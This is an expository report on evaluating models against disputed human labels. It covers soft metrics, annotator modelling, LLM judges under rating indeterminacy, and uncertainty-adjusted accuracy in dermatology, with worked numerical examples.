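Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that disagreement among annotators is often information about the item. Assuming a single correct answer is sensible for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?", on which nearly everyone agrees, but less so when people judge whether a comment is toxic or interpret an indirect reply. If someone responds to "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent", some readers will take that as a yes and others as a no, and both readings are valid.

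Plank calls this *human label variation* rather than "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all be right. Citing a 2021 survey by Alexandra Uma and colleagues, Plank writes that annotators disagree irreconcilably on almost every task in language processing and computer vision. In a study of whether one sentence follows from another, at least 20 percent of the examples had more than one plausible answer.

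If the differences between experts' answers are informative, a majority vote discards that information, and accuracy can't show whether a model has learned it. A model that is certain of the majority answer gets the same credit as one that chooses it but recognizes that people are split. Plank notes that most papers on learning from disagreement still tested their models against single answers. But Plank also calls separating real variation from errors an important open problem.

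### Soft metrics

A *soft metric* compares the distribution of experts' answers with the model's. Let p(c) be the share of experts who gave answer c, and q(c) the probability that the model gives it.

- *Cross-entropy* is −Σ p(c) ln q(c). It is high when the model gives little probability to an answer that many experts chose.
- *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is Σ p(c) ln(p(c)/q(c)). This is the cross-entropy minus the lowest value it could have for that item, so a perfect match scores 0.
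- *Jensen–Shannon divergence* takes the midpoint between p and q, calculates the KL divergence of each from it, and averages the two.
- *Manhattan distance* is Σ |p(c) − q(c)|, which runs from 0 to 2.
- *Soft accuracy* is the overlap between the distributions, Σ min(p(c), q(c)). It equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance.

Suppose that six experts out of ten choose answer A and four choose B. The table scores four possible predictions.

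| Model's probability for A | Majority vote | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon | Manhattan | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | right | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | right | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | right | infinite | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | wrong | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Predictions of 0.6 and 1.0 are both correct by majority vote but score very differently on every soft metric. A prediction of 0.4 is wrong by majority vote, but it scores better than 0.9 or 1.0 on all the soft metrics because it is closer to the actual split.

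Cross-entropy has two problems. It becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that even one expert chose, so a single careless click can ruin a model's average. It also depends on how much the experts disagree. The best possible score on this item is 0.67, while a model that gives A a probability of only 0.6 on an item where all ten experts chose A scores 0.51. The lower score looks better, although the prediction is worse. KL divergence fixes the second problem but not the first.

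*Learning with Disagreements* (LeWiDi) is a series of contests in predicting how people's judgments vary. One edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), asked for the distribution of annotators' interpretations, and the organizers scored entries partly with cross-entropy. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues replaced cross-entropy in the next edition, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), because earlier research had found that it could give counterintuitive results. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), which tests prompted language models, uses Jensen–Shannon divergence as its main measure but still reports cross-entropy to allow comparison with the 2023 contest.

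For ratings on a scale, Leonardelli and colleagues used the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. In one of their examples, four people rated how sarcastic the reply "hi" was on a scale from 1 to 6, giving it 1, 3, 1 and 2. A model that is certain of 4 has a Wasserstein distance of 2.25 from these ratings, and one that is certain of 6 has a distance of 4.25. The Manhattan distance is 2 for both, because neither prediction matches any of the ratings.

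An evaluator can also test whether the model is less certain on the items that divide experts more. *Entropy*, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), measures how spread out a distribution is, and the evaluator correlates the experts' entropy with the model's across all items. The correlation can only supplement the other metrics because it ignores which answers the model prefers. For example, on an item with two possible answers, a model that gives 0.4 to A when the experts give it 0.6 has the same entropy as the experts.

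### How many raters a soft label needs

The experts who judge an item are a sample of those who could have judged it. If a share p of all experts would choose A, the share who choose A in a random sample of n experts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6, this is about 0.22 with five experts, 0.07 with 50 and 0.05 with 100.

An error of 0.22 is large. When 60 percent of all experts favour A, there is a 32 percent chance that most of a panel of five will choose B, and a 9 percent chance that all five will choose the same answer. A three-to-two split on a single item is therefore weak evidence about how experts in general would divide.

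Sampling error also prevents a perfect model from getting a perfect score. A model that predicted the true share of 0.6 would still have an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from panels of five. Averaging over many items makes comparisons between models more reliable, because every model is scored against the same panels, but it doesn't bring a perfect model's average distance down to zero.

With so few raters, the Manhattan distance can even reward exaggeration. If the true share is 0.7 and the panel has five raters, the expected distance is 0.35 for a prediction of 0.7 but 0.33 for a prediction of 0.8, because the most likely split is four to one. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its expected value is lowest at the true share however many raters there are, so dropping it gives up that advantage.

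### Predicting each annotator's answer

Soft labels record how many people gave each answer but not who they were. In another LeWiDi dataset, annotators judged whether two questions mean the same thing, on a scale from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the four annotators answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, which matches none of their opinions. The soft label shows this split but not whether the same two people always read such questions more loosely.

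An *annotator model* predicts how a particular person will answer. Its input includes the item and information about the person, such as an identification number, age and nationality, or some earlier answers. The evaluator can check each prediction against that person's answer, so this test doesn't require the panel to represent anyone else. Counting the predicted answers also gives a predicted soft label.

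The 2025 contest scored both abilities, with one track for the distribution and another for each annotator's answer. It used four datasets:

- sarcasm, with 7,036 replies that outside observers and the people who wrote them rated from 1 to 6;
- irony, with 18,778 exchanges from social media in nine languages, each judged ironic or not by about five people;
- paraphrase, with 500 pairs of questions rated by the same four annotators;
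- inference, with 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators said whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or neither, and could choose more than one answer.

Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table compares the best score on each dataset with two baselines, one that always gives the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data and one that answers at random. Lower scores are better.

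| Data | Distribution: best | Most frequent | Random | Individuals: best | Most frequent | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Irony | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase | 0.98 | 3.23 | 3.35 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Inference | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The distribution scores are Wasserstein distances for sarcasm and paraphrase and versions of the Manhattan distance for the other two, so they can't be compared across rows. The scores for individuals are either error rates or average distances as a share of the scale.

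The best systems beat the baselines everywhere, but by very different amounts. On irony, the winner got 29 percent of individual answers wrong, compared with 32 percent for a program that predicted the same answer for everyone. No other team did significantly better than that program. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large pool of 506 annotators made individuals hard to predict. The best score for predicting the distribution of irony answers was 0.42, where lower is better. This result may be stronger than it appears, because with about five raters per item even a perfect model would score well above zero.

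The paraphrase and inference results are much better, but those datasets have only four annotators each, who also wrote explanations for their answers. The three leading systems for predicting individual annotators' answers used these explanations. Few datasets include them, so the results may not hold for datasets with only labels.

Opt-ICL, the overall winner on both tracks, was a language model with extra training on more than 40 datasets rich in human disagreement. When it predicted a person's answer, its developers gave it as many of that person's earlier answers as possible. These examples produced large gains, while demographic information made almost no difference. Another team, however, found that nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller model. The three best systems all predicted individual answers and derived the distribution from them, which suggests that modelling individuals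 is a good way to predict how a group's answers will vary.

Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest didn't show whether a system can predict how someone will answer without having seen their earlier answers.

### Training on soft labels

Evaluators can also test whether models match human disagreement better when trained on it. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small classifiers on the same data. One in each pair learned from the full distribution of answers, and the other learned from only the majority answer.

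| Data | Annotators per item | KL, majority training | KL, soft-label training | Accuracy, majority training | Accuracy, soft-label training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Photographs, many of them ambiguous | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Soft-label training reduced the KL divergence by 13, 16 and 32 percent, or about 20 percent on average. The abstract gives an average of 32 percent, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because soft-label training minimizes the quantity the test measures, while majority training pushes a model towards certainty.

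Soft labels improved accuracy on the inference questions and made no significant difference elsewhere, so matching the distribution of answers did not make the models worse at predicting the majority answer. The entropy correlation on the inference questions rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is a clear improvement, but the model was still a poor guide to which questions divided people.

Singh and colleagues conclude that where people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target, and that a model reporting 60 percent confidence on a 60–40 split is more valuable than one reporting certainty. This is convincing for politeness, which depends on how people react, but less convincing for the photographs. A blurred animal is either a cat or a dog regardless of how people label it, so a model that can identify it should be more confident than they are.

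### Whether language models reproduce human disagreement

Both annotator models and soft-label training need several human answers per item. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that new tasks often lack these, for example when researchers collect preferences between chatbots' answers. A general language model that could predict the division of opinion from the instructions alone would be useful.

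Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. They gave each model a text and the coding instructions, asked for a probability for every category, and compared the probabilities with human votes. The texts were 3,575 news sentences, which five people had each classified as factual, opinion or mixed, and 2,235 online comments that at least two people had checked for hate speech.

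Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human votes on both datasets, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.13 on the news sentences and 0.18 on the comments. When Wang and Li kept only its most likely category, the divergence rose to 0.26 and 0.23. The other two models also did better with their full probabilities on both datasets. Full probabilities have an easy advantage in this comparison, because almost any hedging brings a prediction closer to a divided vote.

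A stricter check compared only sentences that a model had put in the same category. Among sentences labeled factual, those given a higher probability generally had a larger share of human votes for "factual", and the same was true of opinion. This shows that the models' probabilities contained some information about which sentences would divide people. Sentences labeled mixed showed no such pattern.

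Wang and Li also tried the probabilities in the kind of analysis that social scientists label texts for, such as measuring whether left-wing and right-wing sources publish more opinion than centrist ones. When they corrected the models' output with a small sample of human labels, the probabilities gave smaller errors than single categories in all nine comparisons. Without human labels, the probabilities were better in only five of the nine.

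Other evidence is less encouraging. An earlier study cited in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* found that language models had limited success predicting disagreement about inference. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. For now, a language model's probabilities can supplement human answers but can't replace them as a reference.

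### What forced choice hides

The soft label described so far counts the experts' answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that the usual way of asking for those answers already distorts the reference. Raters normally make a *forced choice*, picking one answer even if they find several reasonable. They could instead give a *response set*, which contains every answer they find reasonable.

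Suppose raters must classify a comment as toxic or not. A rater's response set, the answers they accept, can be only "yes", only "no", or both. If raters who accept both answers pick "no" three times out of four when forced to choose, three very different groups of raters can produce the same votes.

| Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept both | Forced choice | Find "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
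| 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% yes, 60% no | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% yes, 60% no | 70% |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 40% yes, 60% no | 100% |

People in the first group firmly disagree, while everybody in the last group accepts that the comment could be toxic and most also accept that it might not be. The soft label is the same in all three groups, but a website that removes any comment most people accept could be toxic should keep this one in the first group and remove it in the other two.

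An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out how a rater's real opinion turns into a recorded vote:

O = F(Eθ).

Here θ is the distribution of true response sets, which raters would consistently give if they worked carefully. E is a table of error rates that gives the probability that a rater with one true response set reports another. F gives the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each answer when forced to choose one. O is the resulting distribution of votes.

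In the second group, θ is 30 percent only "yes", 30 percent only "no" and 40 percent both. Suppose a quarter of the raters who would accept both on reflection overlook the toxic reading and report only "no". The reported sets are then 30 percent only "yes", 40 percent only "no" and 30 percent both. The forced choice sends a quarter of the raters who reported both to "yes" and the rest to "no", so the final vote is 37.5 percent "yes" and 62.5 percent "no".

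θ generally can't be recovered from the vote. Its three shares add up to 100 percent, which leaves two unknown numbers, but the vote gives only one. Even with no errors and F known exactly, as in the table, infinitely many other mixtures would fit the vote equally well. Hiring more raters would only measure the 40 percent more precisely. The problem grows with the number of answers, since three answers allow seven response sets.

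The missing information for a yes-or-no question is a single number, β, which is the share of those who voted "no" who also find "yes" reasonable. The share of all raters who find "yes" reasonable is then

share voting "yes" + β × share voting "no".

β is 0, 0.5 and 1 in the three groups, which gives the 40, 70 and 100 percent in the last column. An evaluator can estimate β by asking some raters for both a forced choice and a response set.

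Adding a third option, "maybe", can avoid the problem if raters are clearly instructed to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Each response set then has its own option, so a rater's choice shows every answer they consider reasonable. An explicit tie option does the same for comparisons between two outputs.

### Choosing a judge from ambiguous ratings

Developers use language models as judges and often select them by how well they agree with human ratings. Forced choice, which makes each rater pick a single answer, can distort this measure. If a human and a judge both accept "yes" and "no" for an ambiguous comment, but the human picks "no" and the judge picks "yes", the evaluator records a disagreement where none exists. Forced choice can also hide a disagreement when two raters pick the same answer but only one of them finds the other answer acceptable.

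Guerdan and colleagues tested how often this leads to a bad choice of judge, using nine commercial language models and 11 tasks that involved rating texts for qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Judges selected by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets.

One study tested AI judges on two practical tasks: blocking the same outputs that human raters would block, and estimating how common a property is, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are toxic. Its preferred measure of agreement compares the share of human raters who include each answer in their response sets with the share of the judge's repeated runs that include it, then adds up the squared differences.

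The earlier version, which covers eight models, shows where the errors come from. On a task about the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 among the judges, so they differed in how they chose between answers they found reasonable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent, but one version of KL divergence ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although its estimate was 28 percentage points further off. On a sentence inference task, a standard agreement statistic identified the best judge, so forced choice does not always mislead. The documentation for the team's code, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, gives an example in which the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth under the standard method.

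These results are limited because the existing datasets contained only forced choices from humans. Guerdan and colleagues observed response sets only from the language models, and constructed the human ones by assuming different values of β. The experiments therefore show what would happen if human raters often accept more than one answer, but don't measure how often they do. The comparison also somewhat favours response sets, because the researchers used them to define good performance on the two jobs.

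Still, the remedy takes fairly few extra ratings. In the earlier version, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate β and select judges almost as well as full response sets did. If the evaluator has only forced-choice ratings, soft metrics are safer than majority votes. The best of these metrics did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 or 0.3.

### Mistakes and minority views

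Scoring a model on how closely it matches the distribution of expert answers gives a mistake the same weight as a considered opinion. Suppose one of three radiologists spots a fracture and the other two miss it. The soft label for "fracture" is then one third. A model that is certain of the fracture has a soft accuracy of 0.33, while a model that gives it a probability of one third gets a perfect score. The soft metric rewards the second model for reproducing an oversight like those Duggan and colleagues found among their radiologists.

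This is a serious objection for questions with a true answer, and advocates of soft labels don't have a complete reply. Their best reply is that evaluators can remove errors first and keep the remaining differences. The inference data in the LeWiDi contest come from a project designed to do this. After giving their answers and explanations, the four annotators judged whether each explanation was valid, making 7,732 judgments in all. The contest used only the original answers, so its reference still contained any mistakes this check had found.

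Removing errors also requires deciding what counts as an error. For *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), three people marked the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two marked an emotion in most sentences, but the third did so in only 184. That annotator might have found the book unemotional, which would be a legitimate minority view, or might have skipped most of the work.

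The agreement scores depend on what a blank means. If it means "no emotion", the third annotator's agreement with the others is about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On just the 184 sentences that annotator labelled, it is 0.38 with one and 0.39 with the other, not far below the other two's agreement with each other, which is 0.49. Ohman and Koufakou concluded that the annotator had not engaged with the task, because the labelled sentences were not the most emotional ones, the same person had done similarly sparse work elsewhere, and there was a separate option for "no emotion". They therefore treated the blanks as missing. For a sentence that the other two annotators marked as fearful and the third left blank, this changes the soft label for fear from 0.67 to 1.

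Response sets don't remove errors either, but they may make them less harmful when the aim is to choose between judges. According to the documentation for Guerdan and colleagues' code, even hastily collected response sets rank judges reliably, because human errors affect the reference for every judge alike. This is reassuring if the errors are random, but a judge that makes the same mistakes as the humans will look better than it is.

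### Whose answers count

Even without errors, a soft label describes only the people the evaluator asked. Suppose that 10 percent of American raters and 80 percent of Dutch raters would call the "Cheesehead" sentence derogatory. A panel with nine Americans for every Dutch rater gives an expected soft label of 0.17, and an equal mix gives 0.45. Neither number is more accurate until the evaluator decides which population the model should match. A majority vote involves the same choice, but the result doesn't show it because both panels would most likely answer "no".

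For technical questions, evaluators have to decide who counts as an expert. If general practitioners and dermatologists tend to read a photograph differently, adding more general practitioners moves the soft label towards their reading, whether or not it is right.

As a partial solution, an evaluator could use annotator models to predict how each kind of person would answer, then weight the predictions to match the population that the system will serve. The models would have to work for people outside the training data, which LeWiDi did not test. Demographic groups would also have to predict individual answers well, but for the contest's winner they added almost nothing to a person's earlier answers. The two more active Hemingway readers had similar backgrounds, as both were women in their mid-twenties, native English speakers and research assistants in related fields, but they chose the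 same main emotion for only 42 percent of the sentences.

Plank recommends that researchers publish every annotator's answers, with information about the annotators' backgrounds where they can do so responsibly. Later users can then reweight the answers for a different population or exclude an annotator they have reason to distrust, which they can't do with only the final percentages.

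## Reporting a range of scores when the truth is uncertain

Evaluators usually report a single score, even when they keep every expert's answer, but a different panel of experts might have produced a different score. Some researchers argue that evaluators should instead report a range of scores that reflects uncertainty about the reference answers.

The simplest range runs from the lowest score the model could have to the highest. Suppose a test has 100 items, experts have settled 70 of them, and a model gets 60 of those right. If the evaluator knows nothing about the other 30, the model may have got all of them wrong or all of them right, so its accuracy is between 60 and 90 percent. This range is wide, and a better model doesn't narrow it, because the width always equals the share of unsettled items.

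### Using partial knowledge of the open items

Guerdan and colleagues, whose framework includes the "Cheesehead" example, show how an evaluator can narrow the range. They assume that an ambiguous item has several correct answers, its *valid response set*, and they count the model as right if it gives any of them. For "Cheesehead", both "yes" and "no" are correct. Scoring against a single gold label counts some of these correct answers as wrong. In a simulation, it underestimated the model's accuracy, and the error grew with the share of ambiguous items.

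Working out the valid response set for every item could be impractical, but two proposed intervals require less information. The *prevalence bound* uses only an estimate of how many items are ambiguous, which an evaluator can get by checking a random sample. The *partition bound* also uses a list of the ambiguous items.

Suppose 30 of the 100 items are ambiguous, and the model matches the gold label on 60 of the 70 clear items and 18 of the 30 ambiguous ones. If every gold label is a correct answer, though not always the only one, the model's accuracy is at least 78 percent. For an evaluator who doesn't know which items are ambiguous, the upper limit is 100 percent, because all 22 mismatches could be on ambiguous items and could be correct. Knowing which items are ambiguous lowers that limit to 90 percent, because only the 12 mismatches on those items could be correct. The partition bound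 was also much narrower than the other bound in the simulation.

Rater error widens the range again. If up to five gold labels may be mistakes, as many as five of the model's matches could be wrong, or as many as five of its mismatches on clear items could be right, so the range becomes 73 to 95 percent. The framework keeps rater error separate from ambiguity because "yes" doesn't become a correct answer when a rater chooses it carelessly.

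The difficult part is finding the ambiguous items. Guerdan and colleagues suggest sorting the items by how much the raters agree and treating those below a threshold as ambiguous. But agreement is an imperfect guide to ambiguity, and if some items are misclassified, the true accuracy may lie outside the range.

### Sampling possible truths

Bounds treat all the possibilities alike, even when five experts out of six gave the same answer. Stutz and colleagues, in the dermatology study described earlier, give more weight to the answers that the experts' judgments support. Their method, which also appears in the revised version of the study, *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (2025), works as follows:

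1. Several experts annotate each case.
2. A statistical model works out which *plausibilities* fit the annotations. Plausibilities are a probability distribution over the possible answers to one case, such as 60 percent hemangioma and 40 percent melanoma. Many distributions could have produced the same few annotations, so the result is a *posterior*, which gives each of them a weight.
3. A program draws many samples of plausibilities from the posterior.
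4. In each sample, the answer with the highest plausibility serves as the truth.
5. The *annotation certainty* of the case is the share of samples that have the most common of these top answers.
6. The *uncertainty-adjusted accuracy* is the model's accuracy against the sampled truths, averaged over all samples and cases.

The average is a single number, but an evaluator who keeps the score from each sample also gets a range.

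When each expert gives one answer, the posterior can be a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. It has one parameter for each possible answer c:

μ(c) = γ × s(c) + α.

Here s(c) is the number of experts who chose c, γ is how much the evaluator trusts each expert, and α is a small starting value that keeps every answer possible.

Suppose that two doctors choose hemangioma and one chooses melanoma, that no other condition is possible, and that γ and α are both 1. The parameters are then 3 and 2. The plausibility of hemangioma averages 3/5 but varies widely between samples. It exceeds one half in 11/16 of them, so the annotation certainty is 69 percent. A model that answers "hemangioma" scores 0.69 on this case and one that answers "melanoma" scores 0.31, whereas scoring against the majority vote would give them 1 and 0.

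The method handles annotation uncertainty better than inherent uncertainty. If 100 doctors split 60 to 40 between hemangioma and melanoma, hemangioma ranks first in about 98 percent of samples. The evaluator can be almost sure which condition most doctors would choose, but 40 percent would still choose melanoma, and a model that also chooses melanoma scores close to zero. Stutz and colleagues found high certainty for most photographs in a collection where an average of 222 people had rated each one for beauty, but they warn that this doesn't mean the raters agreed. As a partial remedy, they propose comparing the model's top few answers with the same number of most plausible answers, so that a close runner-up also counts.

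### Turning ranked diagnoses into probabilities

Each dermatologist in the study listed possible conditions and gave a confidence level for each. One doctor's "high" may be another's "medium", so the researchers kept only the order of each doctor's conditions. This gives a *partial ranking*, in which conditions with the same confidence are tied and the hundreds of unlisted conditions share last place.

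*Inverse rank normalization* (IRN) is a simple way to combine such lists. A condition gets 1 point from each doctor who ranks it first, 1/2 from each who ranks it second and 1/3 from each who ranks it third, and tied conditions share the points for their place. The evaluator adds up each condition's points from all the doctors and divides by the total for all conditions. The table applies this to the case from the start of the report, in which six dermatologists differed over a possible melanoma.

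| Doctor's list | Hemangioma | Melanoma | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another condition, then hemangioma, then melanoma | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Two other conditions, in order | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Hemangioma, then melanoma tied with two others | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Hemangioma, melanoma and skin tag tied | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Melanoma only | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Hemangioma, then melanoma, then another condition | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
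| Total | 2.83 | 2.33 | 3.50 |

Hemangioma gets 33 percent of the points and melanoma 27 percent, so standard evaluation takes hemangioma as the truth.

That result depends on letting some doctors give out more points than others, which is arbitrary. A doctor who ranks three conditions in order gives out 1.83 points, while the doctor who listed only melanoma gives out 1. If every doctor gave out the same total, melanoma would win narrowly, with 32 percent against 30. Ties also have an odd effect, because a condition that shares first place with two others gets 0.33 points, the same as a condition alone in third place.

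IRN gives only one set of probabilities, so there is nothing to sample. Stutz and colleagues therefore built a probabilistic version that multiplies these probabilities by γ and uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Sampling from this distribution produces a range of scores, but the method still uses IRN's arbitrary points.

Their other method, the *Plackett–Luce model*, describes how a doctor might produce a ranked list. The doctor picks the first condition with a probability equal to its plausibility, then picks each later condition from those that remain, in proportion to their plausibilities. Suppose hemangioma has a plausibility of 0.5, melanoma 0.3 and everything else 0.2. The probability of listing hemangioma first and melanoma second is 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.30, and the probability of the reverse order is 0.3 × 0.5/0.7, or about 0.21.

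If a doctor ranks the two conditions as tied for first, the model adds these probabilities to get 0.51. It therefore treats a tie as an order that the doctor didn't state. This is like the soft reading of a polytomy, and it would be wrong if the doctor meant that the two conditions were equally likely.

Summing over every order quickly becomes impractical, since ten tied conditions can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. Stutz and colleagues found a shortcut that goes through the subsets of the tied conditions, and ten conditions have only 1,024 subsets. The posterior has no simple formula, so a program alternates between filling in possible orders for the ties and drawing new plausibilities that fit those orders.

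### Results in dermatology

The data covered about 16,000 cases from 17 clinical sites in California and Hawaii. Each case had up to three photographs, and at least three dermatologists had annotated it. Stutz and colleagues trained 30 classifiers to choose among 419 conditions, picked four at random and tested them on about 1,900 cases. Their main measure was *top-3 accuracy*, which counts a case as correct if the true condition is among the classifier's three most probable conditions.

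The researchers conclude that standard evaluation can overestimate performance by several percentage points. Part of that difference may arise because they trained the classifiers to predict IRN probabilities and kept the version of each classifier that best matched the top IRN label. The standard score therefore measures agreement with a target the classifiers had been tuned to match.

Three of their example cases show how much the scores can change. In the table, the standard score is 1 if the classifier's three conditions include the condition with the most IRN points.

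| Case | Classifier | Standard score | Adjusted, Plackett–Luce | Adjusted, probabilistic IRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible melanoma | A | 1 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Ulcer | A | 0 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Ulcer | D | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Scalp condition | A | 1 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Scalp condition | B | 1 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

In the melanoma case, classifier A got full marks for a list that left out melanoma, the most dangerous condition the doctors had named. For the ulcer, three doctors named five conditions between them. Cellulitis was the top label only because one doctor had listed nothing else. Standard evaluation therefore scored D as right and A as wrong, although the evidence favoured D only slightly. For the scalp condition, standard evaluation gave A and B the same score, but B's list covered more of what the doctors had suggested.

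The adjustment lowers the score when a classifier matches the standard label and raises it when the classifier doesn't. A good classifier matches more often than not, so its average score usually falls. Guerdan and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction because they count any acceptable answer as correct. Stutz and colleagues assume that each sample has one correct answer, so a classifier that matches the label may still be wrong. The two results are compatible, but an evaluator has to decide which assumption fits the task before choosing a method.

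The adjustment matters much less for everyday photographs. In CIFAR10, 178 of the 10,000 test images (1.8 percent) have less than 99 percent certainty; the first version of the study mistakenly gives 0.2 percent. It matters more when labels are more subjective. In a set of Wikipedia discussion comments, each rated by about ten people, certainty was low for about half of the comments that most of their raters found toxic.

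The dermatology reference also seems weakest for high-risk cases, where errors are most dangerous. These cases had fewer annotators on average than low-risk ones, yet their annotators named more distinct conditions.

### How much to trust the annotators

The size of the range depends on γ, the assumed reliability of the annotators, and the annotations alone may not determine γ. Stutz and colleagues suggest asking an expert in the field, estimating γ from rating data or, if neither works, reporting results for several values. They tried values from 10 to 100 for the probabilistic version of IRN, where γ acts as the number of annotators. In the melanoma case, hemangioma ranks above melanoma in about 60 percent of samples at γ = 10 and about 78 percent at γ = 100. But the case had only six annotators, so setting γ to 100 assumes far more evidence than there was.

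Reliability can also change which model looks better. Suppose three doctors judge 100 yes-or-no cases and split two to one on 60 of them. Model X agrees with the majority on all 60 split cases but only 30 of the 40 unanimous ones. Model Y agrees with the majority on 45 of the split cases and all 40 unanimous ones. The table uses the Dirichlet formula with α = 1.

| γ | Certainty, split case | Certainty, unanimous case | Model X | Model Y |
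|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 94% | 70% | 73% |
| 2 | 77% | 99% | 76% | 78% |
| 5 | 89% | over 99% | 84% | 82% |
| 10 | 96% | over 99% | 88% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 90% | 85% |

Y is better if the doctors' votes are weak evidence, because its mistakes are on cases where the majority could easily be wrong, while X is better if the votes are strong evidence. Scoring by majority vote favours X only because it assumes the majority is always right.

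In at least 250 of the dermatology cases, raising the reliability did not seem to increase the certainty. Stutz and colleagues take this as evidence that the photographs were ambiguous. Ties between diagnoses could also explain it. If three doctors each name a different condition, the conditions are tied at every value of γ, so the certainty stays the same even if a fourth doctor could easily have settled the matter.

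The method also assumes that annotators judge independently given the plausibilities, much as Dawid and Skene's model assumes independence given the true class. If three doctors share a teacher, an evaluator might count their agreement as one vote, which lowers the certainty of a unanimous yes-or-no case from 94 to 75 percent. Lowering γ for every case can approximate this adjustment, but it also discounts doctors who judged independently.

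The method also simplifies by basing the plausibilities only on the annotations, not on the photograph. It therefore can't distinguish a clear case from an ambiguous one on which three doctors happened to agree.

### Scores by level of agreement

An evaluator can report separate scores for cases with different levels of expert agreement instead of choosing a reliability. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution* (Rikhye et al., 2024) does this for an AI system's top-3 accuracy. On the larger dataset, accuracy was 82 percent when a panel of three dermatologists agreed, 75 percent when two of them agreed and 63 percent when all three differed. The last group made up 41 percent of the data. On a smaller dataset, accuracy did not fall steadily as agreement fell, and the figures were 72, 76 and 62 percent.

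The fall probably comes partly from harder cases and partly from a less reliable reference, and the figures don't separate the two. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that human experts, too, can score no better than a random labeller when the reference is uncertain enough. If a yes-or-no label is effectively a coin toss, everyone can expect to score 50 percent. A low score on the disputed cases is therefore weak evidence that a system is bad, and equal scores there are weak evidence that two systems are equally good.

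### Ranking cases with probabilistic labels

Medical software often ranks patients by risk, and evaluators usually measure this with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition ranks above one without it. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) collected formulas for using probabilities in place of yes-or-no labels. If pᵢ is the probability that case i has the condition, the *soft AUROC* is

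Σ pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) / (n⁺n⁻),

where the sum covers every pair in which the model ranks case j above case i. The totals n⁺ and n⁻ are the sums of pᵢ and of 1 − pᵢ over all the cases.

Suppose that 3, 2, 1 and 0 of three doctors find the condition in patients P, Q, R and S.

| Model's ranking | AUROC with majority labels | Soft AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Q, P, R, S | 1.00 | 0.78 |
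| P, R, Q, S | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The second and third rankings each swap two neighbouring patients whose votes differ by one. The soft version penalizes both swaps equally, but the majority version penalizes only the one that crosses its dividing line. The best possible soft score here is 0.86, so a soft score below the ordinary one doesn't by itself mean the model is worse than it appeared.

Lionetti and colleagues compared four image-recognition networks on nine tasks involving skin lesions and chest X-rays. Soft scores were lower and closer together than ordinary scores, and they often changed which network came first. VGG-16, the oldest of the four, came first on several tasks. When the researchers resampled the annotations, soft scores gave more stable rankings.

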